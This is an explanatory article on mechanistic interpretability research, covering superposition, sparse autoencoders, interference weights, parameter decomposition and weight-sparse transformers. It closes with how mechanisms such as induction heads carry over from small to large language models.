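In a toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features also formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues found this almost "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly a quirk of the toy model. They were also very unsure which of their results would carry over to real networks.

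Later studies of similar models have qualified these results. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which also gives every feature equal importance, distinguishes partial superposition, where some features overlap and the network drops others, from full superposition, where it stores them all. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) removes the assumption that features occur independently. If two features often occur together, a positive overlap between them can make the network's output more accurate rather than adding noise.

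### Computing with more features than neurons

A network has to compute with its features as well as store them, and computing seems to need more neurons than storing. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for many tasks, computing m features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, while storing them can take as few as log m. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, these formulas give about 3,700 neurons for computing and 14 for storing.

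Trained examples have been hard to find. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a "compressed computation" network that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. It had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of its 100 inputs. A residual connection supplied the xᵢ term by carrying the inputs around the neurons, but it represented them in overlapping directions, so every output also received small amounts of the other inputs.

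This mixing explained the result. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that the network's advantage over one that computes only 50 functions grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. The neurons apparently reduced the loss by correcting the mixing, not by computing extra functions, so the low loss was misleading about what the network did.

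Researchers have since trained a network with the same numbers of inputs and neurons that does seem to compute in superposition. They removed the residual connection and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. Under squared error, the network computes half the functions well and ignores the rest. The fourth power penalises large errors so heavily that computing all 100 functions approximately gives a lower loss. Each input has its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the network computes the output for that input mainly from those neurons. A version rebuilt from these combinations and three numbers had a loss about 13% higher than the original's.

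Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a different mechanism for another task. The network received 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and had to report for each of the 4,950 pairs whether both were on. It had 1,000 neurons. For any pair, the neurons fall into four groups, because each neuron gives each input either a small positive weight or a larger negative one. With typical weights of 0.1 and −0.25 and a bias of 0.05, ignoring the other inputs, the groups respond as follows:

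| Inputs | Both weights positive (A) | First positive (B) | Second positive (C) | Both negative (D) | 4 × (A + D − B − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Second on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| First on | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column shows the correct answer. Each neuron belongs to one of these groups for every pair, so all 1,000 contribute to all 4,950 answers. The third active input adds noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons. Removing one neuron would therefore make every answer slightly worse. Even when there were enough neurons for one per pair, training did not produce a separate neuron for each answer.

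### Sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, a researcher could look for those directions instead of studying neurons. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They called a model like this the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand".

They first tried to train models without superposition by limiting how many neurons could be active at once. The neurons were still polysemantic, and a small example shows why. Suppose four equally common situations each have a different correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to one situation, the model gets that one right and otherwise must guess among three tokens, for an average loss of 0.82 nats. If it responds to two situations, the model always guesses between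 two tokens, for a loss of 0.69 nats. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, so superposition cannot be the only reason that neurons respond to unrelated things.

The researchers then left the transformer alone and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on its activations. The autoencoder describes the list x of 512 neuron activations as a sum of feature directions dᵢ:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

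fᵢ(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, Wₑ and bₑ calculate the strengths from the activations, and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

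One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron behaved similarly, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using the feature.

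To test more typical features, one of the researchers scored examples without knowing whether they came from features or neurons. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and the median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. The language model Claude also wrote explanations of features and neurons, then used them to guess which tokens each one made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

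The researchers repeated the procedure on a second transformer with a different random starting point. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so the features are mostly similar from one run to the next. But the number of features depends on the size of the autoencoder. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 features had three, including one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

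Replacing the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provides. The largest autoencoder, with 256 features per neuron, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned that each further gain may require many more features, and that they had not shown every feature to be interpretable.

### Weights that serve no purpose

Features can be clear even when the connections between them are not. The activations of the two transformers' Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a correlation of only 0.23. Both features raised the scores of Arabic characters, while their effects on thousands of other tokens looked like unrelated noise.

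Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain this noise in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that returns to the 2022 toy model. Multiplying Wᵀ by W gives a table of the connections from each input feature to each output feature. The network never stores these virtual weights separately, but they describe its behaviour. Because the task is to copy each feature, an ideal table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. In the pentagon's table, the off-diagonal entries are 0.31 or −0.81. Olah and colleagues call these entries interference weights. Someone who read the table without knowing the task might conclude that the network had learned that one feature rules out another.

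In the simplest toy models, the useful weights are mostly larger than the interference weights, so they are easy to tell apart. When Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on a more complex set of connections, the two kinds overlapped in size. They suspect that researchers who want to know whether a model is safe could mostly ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced. Interference weights affect a model's outputs, and they may be one reason that small changes to an input can cause a network to make errors.

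### 331 million connections in a tiny transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a trained language model and measured their effect on its loss. The model is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained its 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English and computer code. They left out the usual rescaling step so that every path through the network is an exact product of matrices.

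They trained a transcoder to replace the MLP's neurons with more readable units. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it is given, whereas a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its 4,096 features can therefore stand in for the neurons as steps in the calculation. A separate correction term makes up for the transcoder's errors, so the rewritten model gives exactly the same outputs as the original.

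The researchers then multiplied out the matrices to get every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions:

| Connection | Millions of virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to output scores | 21.0 |
| Current token or position to features | 21.0 |
| Features to output scores | 16.8 |
| Attended tokens or positions to output scores, for four heads | 83.9 |
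| Attended tokens or positions to features, for four heads | 83.9 |
| Attention scores between tokens or positions, for four heads | 104.9 |

This makes about 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters, so the weights cannot vary independently. For example, the 21 million direct connections to the outputs come from two matrices that together contain about 2.1 million learned numbers. Changing one number to improve one connection also changes thousands of other connections.

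### Effective weights and helpful weights

Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, on average, in nats. For a weight w that leads directly to an output score, the estimate is:

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

Here s is the activity of the weight's source, and p is the probability the model gives to the target token. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 contributes about 0.1 nats each time the source is fully active, while the same weight to a token with probability 0.00001 contributes 0.000005 nats. A large weight can therefore have little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active.

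Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight:

helpfulness = average of [ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the target is the correct token]

Suppose a weight of 1 raises a token's probability from 0.14 to 0.30. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats when that token comes next and lowers it by 0.21 nats when another token does. The weight therefore helps overall if that token comes next more than about 21% of the time. A weight is interference if it is ineffective or harmful.

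The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which ends with the tokens "IN" and "E". After "IN", none of the model's three main paths gives "E" its highest score. The top-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" on the attention path, and "ATION" on the MLP path. The model can still predict "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score, while their top-scoring tokens differ.

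The largest direct weight from "IN" goes to the output "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it changes the output. It persists because the other paths lower the score of "utions" so much that the weight has almost no effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, both sensible continuations of text in capitals.

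Large weights are sometimes helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest output weights lead to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters. For another feature, which responds to the ends of French words, the largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down, but some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

Another feature responds to line breaks in blocks of code. Attention detects that the text is code and activates the feature, unless the current token is another kind of blank character. The researchers found this mechanism through the effective weights. The weight from the line-break token is small, and the weights from other blank characters are strongly negative. The largest positive input weights come from positions, but position has little net effect on the feature because a second position signal,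 which arrives through attention, almost cancels the first.

To see whether these patterns hold more widely, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six groups. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each group, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. One would expect this, because training corrects weights with large harmful effects first.

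### What remains after pruning

The researchers next removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on text held out from training:

| Weights removed | Weights left, in millions | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

The full model improves on random guessing by 4.94 nats per token, so removing 85% of the weights loses 1.4% of that improvement. But the remaining 50 million weights are about 17 times the original model's parameter count. When 99% were removed, leaving roughly as many weights as the original model has, performance was much worse.

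Removing harmful weights instead of ineffective ones would not make the list much shorter. Measuring the helpfulness of every weight was impractical, so Turner and colleagues randomly sampled 7,765. On average, 47.6% of them helped. Tens of percent helped by a statistically clear margin, which means tens of millions of weights in the whole model.

Most of these weights help very little. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million, provide 90% of the total measured help, and that 13.6%, about 45 million, provide 99%. Both estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could change the loss by a different amount.

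Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem is more the choice of units, or basis, than the method of selecting weights. Suppose 500 tokens end words and 1,000 tokens begin them. The rule that a new word follows a finished one would require 500,000 weights between individual tokens, and all of them could be helpful. If the tokens were put into two groups, the same rule would need only 1,500 group memberships and one connection between the groups. No method of pruning individual weights could find that shorter description.

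The argument is plausible because 2.9 million parameters produce all 331 million weights, so a much shorter description of the weights exists. But those parameters are the only such description anyone has, and nobody can read them. Another short description might be unreadable too. Some of what a language model learns, such as which endings complete which technical words, may be a long list of separate facts that grouping would not shorten much.

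The evidence also comes from a single model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped, and several of the transcoder's features were polysemantic. Training either network better might reduce the number of weights needed without a new kind of basis.

Better selection might also help more than Turner and colleagues expect. They doubt that any other way of scoring weights would do much better, but they measured each weight separately. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that considers weights together when learning which to keep. On a toy model with 128 × 128 virtual weights, it separated useful weights from interference so well that the pruned model had a lower loss than the full one. The researchers knew which weights the toy model needed, and the results don't show how the method would perform on the tiny transformer.

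Even a short list of helpful weights would leave Shlegeris's objection to skip-trigrams unanswered, because tokens would still compete for attention.

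## Splitting weights into parts and training sparse models

Turner and colleagues concluded that single connections between tokens and features are poor units for explaining a language model. Researchers have tried to get better units from the weights, either by splitting the weight matrices of an ordinary trained model into simpler parts or by training a new model in which most weights are zero, so that its neurons and connections are easier to understand.

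### Splitting a weight matrix

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a four-layer transformer into parts, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. Bushnaq, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also proposed rewriting a language model as ordinary code.

VPD splits each matrix into rank-one parts. A rank-one part consists of two lists of numbers, V and U. It multiplies its input by V to get a single number, then outputs that number times U. It therefore reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction. A weight matrix W becomes a sum of these parts:

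W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Δ is whatever the parts leave out, and training keeps it small. Infinitely many such splits are possible. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, uses only the matrix itself and never produces more parts than the matrix has rows. VPD can use more parts, because superposition may let a matrix hold more mechanisms than it has dimensions. VPD also selects the parts by their effect on the model's final output.

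The aim is to find parts that the model rarely needs. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. On a text where this fact is irrelevant, removing it from the weights should not change the predictions.

To find out which parts matter where, the researchers train a second network alongside the parts. It reads the model's activations and gives every part a score g between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A score of 1 means that the part has to stay, and 0 means that it can go. They test the scores by rerunning the model with each part multiplied by some strength m:

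W′ = Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ, where g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A part with a score of 1 stays at full strength, while a part with a score of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same whatever strengths the researchers choose. Training penalises both changes in the output and high scores, so that as few parts as possible are treated as necessary.

An easier test would remove all the unneeded parts at once, but some bad explanations would pass it. Suppose that on some input one part adds 5 to an activation and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both could count as unneeded under the easier test, but removing only one shifts the activation by 5. In an extreme case, someone could invent a separate part for every training text and choose its numbers to reproduce the model's output on that text. The parts would be a lookup table unrelated to how the model works,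 yet each would match the model's output perfectly with all the other parts removed. The match would fail once some of the other parts were switched back on.

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the researchers choose some strengths at random and find others by searching for those that make the output as wrong as possible. This search is the "adversarial" part of the method.

Another penalty discourages parts that are needed often. Without it, training could merge two unrelated mechanisms that write in the same direction, because u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ equals u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is a single rank-one part. The researchers aren't confident that this is the best way to measure simplicity.

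### From toy models to a small language model

The approach began with toy models. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) split a network into parts that could each include weights from anywhere in it, so each part took as much memory as the whole network. The method estimated which parts mattered most on an input, then ran the network again with only those. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) had the same aims but used rank-one parts, learned scores for how much each part mattered, and ran the network with parts at random strengths. These changes made the method practical for larger networks.

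Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted that second method to transformers. They first tried it on a two-layer attention-only model that had to learn an induction head. Five of the six query, key and value matrices needed only one part each. The second layer's value matrix needed 11, with about five active at a time, probably because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. The result fits the two-step mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, although the first layer's attention pattern did not closely match the original model's.

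Christensen and Smith then applied the method to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active parts. Suppressing the direction of one part that responded to "Woods" made the model much less likely to predict "golf", but it could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. Because the parts were fitted to two sentences, they provide little information about the rest of GPT-2.

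Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to decompose a whole language model trained on ordinary text. Their transformer has 67 million parameters and a residual stream of 768 numbers, and they trained it on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They split all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million parameters, but not the vocabulary table that holds the rest.

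The decomposition allowed 38,912 parts, and training used 9,972 of them. On average, the model needs 205 parts at each position, or about 2% of those in use. A part of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers and a part of an MLP matrix has 3,840, so the parts in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers. They may be no shorter than the weights as a description of the whole model, but a person studying one prediction can ignore most of them.

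The number of parts used also seems to reflect something about the model. It hardly changed when the researchers varied the number allowed over an eightfold range. By contrast, transcoders, like Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, used more features when given more.

### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The researchers measured the loss with different sets of parts, leaving out Δ. They also worked out how much of the original training compute would have been enough to reach the same loss:

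| Parts in the model | Loss in nats per token | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each part at a random strength between its score and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the parts scored above 0, the model keeps 97% of its improvement over uniform guessing, but the original model had reached the same loss after about an eighth of its training. The third row shows that adding back random amounts of the supposedly unneeded parts lowers the loss, so those parts must help the model predict in ways the scores don't reflect.

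The gap is larger under adversarial search. After 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, the model's predictions differed from the original's by 0.83 nats on average. The difference grew to 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 40 after 320, by which point the predictions were unrelated to the original's. Some combinations of "unneeded" parts can therefore wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want to make the decomposition more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They don't aim for complete robustness, because a strong enough search can break even a correct explanation by adding up many tiny chance overlaps.

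VPD gave a lower loss than transcoders trained in the usual way, for the same number of active units. That comparison gave VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train to match each layer. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same range of objectives, VPD no longer did better on every objective, though it was less prone than transcoders to doing well only on the one it was trained for.

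### What the parts do

Studies of attention usually treat each head as a unit, as Elhage and colleagues did. VPD jointly splits the matrices of all the heads in a layer, so one part can span several heads. In the second layer, one query part and one key part are both needed at almost every position. Together they make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention, while removing most other query parts changed attention very little.

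The same query part also works with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to the most recent of these boundaries, at a distance that varies from head to head. A third pair detects phrases such as "it is". Its query part responds to verbs like "is" and "seems", and its key part responds to "it". The detector is crude, because a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

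To follow a prediction through all four layers, the researchers looked for the smallest set of parts that the model needs for one token. After "The princess lost", it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found one set with the adversarial search and another without it, then measured the probability of "her" using each set:

| What happens to the other parts | With the set of 150 parts | With the set of six parts |
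|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Given random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Given the most harmful strengths found | 0.443 | Below 0.0005 |

The six-part set is easy to read. Four of its parts carry information about being female from "princess" to "lost" through the last layer's attention. The other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The set still works when "lady" replaces "princess", but it gives "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, because it leaves out everything that favours other words. The larger set contains almost the same two paths along with well over a hundred other parts, and the researchers did not try to explain them all.

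They also studied a prompt with an open angle bracket, "< u , v", where the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. In the second layer, attention carries information about the bracket forward, using the general preference for recent tokens and punctuation. The third layer uses this information to form a query for an opening bracket or similar mark. When the researchers removed the third layer's attention output at "v", the model still predicted a closing bracket but lacked the information about which kind. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.08 to 0.28.

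If the parts are real mechanisms, changing one should have a predictable effect. To test this, the researchers chose a part that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its output direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. They compared it with LoRA, a common method that trains a small correction to the weights from examples. With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near the emoticons but more in the rest of the data. With 947 examples, it had fewer in both places. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, because the model had several parts that dealt almost only with emoticons.

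These analyses show which parts influence one another on a particular prompt, but not the rule by which one part's output depends on another's, so nobody could calculate the model's prediction from the diagram of influences alone. Those rules involve the neurons' nonlinear functions, which the researchers have only begun to study.

### Training with most weights at zero

Leo Gao, who wrote the essay in favour of full understanding, works on the second approach at OpenAI. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one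 in four activations to be nonzero at once.

Each neuron in a weight-sparse model connects to only a few others. Gao writes in the note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the big advantage is that researchers can be sure the model has no interference weights.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. An automatic procedure learned which components to keep by balancing the loss on the task against the size of the circuit. It replaced the others with their average values over the whole training distribution, the harder kind of ablation that Gao favours. The target loss was 0.15 nats, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

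Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model (one with no forced zeros) that had the same loss on ordinary code. Removing a circuit's components from an otherwise intact model badly damaged the model's performance on the task. The researchers then spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

The simplest circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark:

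- In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- In the eleventh layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
- The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value. It copies a positive number if the string began with a double mark and a negative number if it began with a single one, and this selects the matching mark.

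The whole circuit has nine connections. The researchers could follow every weight from the opening mark to the prediction, which nobody had done for Karpathy's quotation cell.

The other two circuits were harder to separate from the rest of the model. In the next table, a channel is one number in the residual stream or in an attention head's query, key or value:

| Task | Components in the explanation | Their connections to the rest of the model |
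|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Two neurons and two attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses nine |
| Close a flat or nested list | Six channels | 283, plus 1,217 for components left out of the explanation |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | Seven attention channels | 100 |

The list circuit chooses between "]" and "]]". One attention head gives roughly equal weight to every token so far and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A second head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. This is much cruder than keeping a stack, and it suggests that a long nested list could make the model output "]" instead of "]]". Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens.

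Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it close a flat list with two. This is stronger evidence than a low loss on the original task, because the explanation predicted mistakes on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists, so they may use a similar method.

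### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and has smaller circuits, because there are more places to put those weights. But the researchers have so far struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to eventually train sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but don't expect sparse training to produce the most capable models.

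They have also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the dense model through a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

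In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the training by starting from a finished dense model. They approximate each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each intermediate unit connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. After they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90 nats. Further training of the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44, almost the same as the 3.45 of a model they had trained to be sparse from the start. The whole process used 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for that model. But the further training changes the weights, so the result is no longer just an approximation of GPT-2's original weights.

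The same researchers tested VPD on a single matrix of GPT-2 small. Unmodified VPD never brought the loss close enough to GPT-2 small's for them to compare circuits fairly, so they had to use a modified version that matched the matrix's output instead of the model's final predictions.

### Readable circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with two-layer models trained on SimpleStories. The main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two language tasks, and two of the three did on a third task. The circuits also looked readable. But earlier work had produced good results on image tasks by selecting parts of a network with random weights, so Drori suspected that the OpenAI procedure could find circuits the model doesn't use.

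In one test, Drori searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task. Normally the model should continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is Mia. The nonsense task was to answer "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The procedure found a circuit that did this correctly more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the model to contain one. It had about 30 components, compared with about 10 for the real task.

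Other circuits did real tasks in a different way from the complete model. In one case, an attention head attended strongly to the name in the complete model but equally to every token in the circuit. The circuit still worked because it kept only value components that respond to names. Individual components also changed roles. One was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the circuit.

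The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The correct pronoun matches the first person's gender, but Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of Drori's 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the circuits they found used the wrong rule and failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the complete model was right 81% of the time on those sentences.

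Part of the trouble may come from rescaling the residual stream before the final scores are computed. Removing most components shrinks the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what remains and can make a few weak signals look decisive. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They worked better on new sentences in one model but worse in a smaller model.

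Drori blames the search for circuits and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori's search set removed components to zero, whereas OpenAI's set them to their average. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more components for the pronoun task. The experiments show that small size and low loss are not enough to establish that a circuit is faithful. This doesn't mean the quotation circuit is wrong, because that circuit was found with averages and the researchers checked its components by hand.

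In a reply, a parameter decomposition researcher reported seeing the same problem in that field. Someone who can remove any components from a large network can get almost any result by choosing ones whose effects cancel out in just the right way. The six-part explanation of "her" is an example. The reply recommends the same remedy as VPD, which is to use a search to choose which of the unselected components to put back. The search should make one choice for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit random noise in each one. Drori suggests finding a better measure of faithfulness, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

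### How much either approach explains

Neither approach has explained a whole model, and neither group of researchers reports what fraction of its model's behaviour it can explain. VPD covers more of its model, since its parts account for every attention and MLP matrix, and the loss table measures how well they reproduce the model's predictions on general text. But listing the parts does not explain the model, and the researchers examined only a few attention patterns and prompts in detail. The sparse-model researchers explained how their models perform three tasks, one of them down to individual weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of these models' computation remain uninterpreted.

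Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) come closest to giving a percentage, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They picked nonzero MLP weights at random and tested whether a short description could predict when each one matters on any text from the model's training distribution. For each weight, they set it to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write small Python functions to identify such tokens.

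They then restored the weight only where the function applied. To pass, this had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The function also couldn't apply to more than half of all tokens. The strictest version of the test repeated this on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
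| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effect on the loss passed the test. This evidence for sparse training doesn't rely on circuits, so Drori's criticism doesn't apply to it. But even these models are far from fully explained, since most of their nonzero weights failed.

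A function that passes shows when a weight matters, but not what the weight contributes. Most passing functions only check for particular tokens, and few use tokens more than two or three positions away. None tracks whether a string is still open, so the method could miss weights that depend on that kind of memory.

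## Looking for small-model mechanisms in large language models

Large language models can close brackets, add numbers and copy names, as small networks can, but they may do so differently. For example, a network could add 3 and 4 by rotating around a circle, looking up a memorised sum or using the method taught in schools. A researcher who thinks a large model uses the same mechanism as a small network has to specify what the two have in common, and then test it.

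### What has to match

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. They can do the same job, sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have a similar geometry. Doing the same job is the minimum requirement. The order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so we have no reason to expect the third head of a layer to do the same thing in two models.

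For comparisons between small and large models, it helps to separate four kinds of match:

| What matches | What a test has to show |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both models get the same kinds of input right, and ideally the same kinds wrong |
| Algorithm | Both compute the same intermediate quantities, and changing one of these changes the output as predicted |
| Components | Similar parts do the work, at similar depths and with similar connections |
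| Course of training | The parts form at a similar point |

Trott tested some of these on previous-token heads, which induction heads rely on. The test used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same text, with nine random starting points for each size. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much attention each head paid to the previous token in ten English stories.

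The heads formed at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. In larger models the heads formed slightly earlier and became stronger. The heads' location was less consistent than their timing. In the smallest models, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

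This was an easy test because the models shared a design and training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues explained in a two-layer model, are the clearest case of a mechanism that carried over from small models to large ones. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported them in models of many sizes, at similar relative depths. Later work found that they develop in similar ways during training. Trott suggests that they are so widespread because spotting repeated tokens directly helps a model predict text. Researchers can also define an induction head in terms of tokens alone, without assuming that the model uses a human concept.

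In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) investigated which kinds of training data produce these heads. They trained one model on text from an artificial grammar that built documents out of segments and sentences, and an identical model on text from an n-gram process, in which each token depended only on the few before it. They compared both with OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model trained on natural language.

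The test for induction heads used sequences of random tokens in which the last token had appeared once before. It measured how much attention the last token paid to the position just after its first appearance. In the grammar-trained model, this attention rose sharply after about 6,000 training steps, following a course comparable to OLMo-1B's. The n-gram model never developed induction heads.

The researchers attribute the difference to the grammar's hierarchical structure. But each document in the grammar's text also had its own set of common words, so earlier parts of a document helped predict later parts. In the n-gram text, only the last few tokens helped predict the next one. Text with no hierarchy might also produce induction heads if each document had its own common words.

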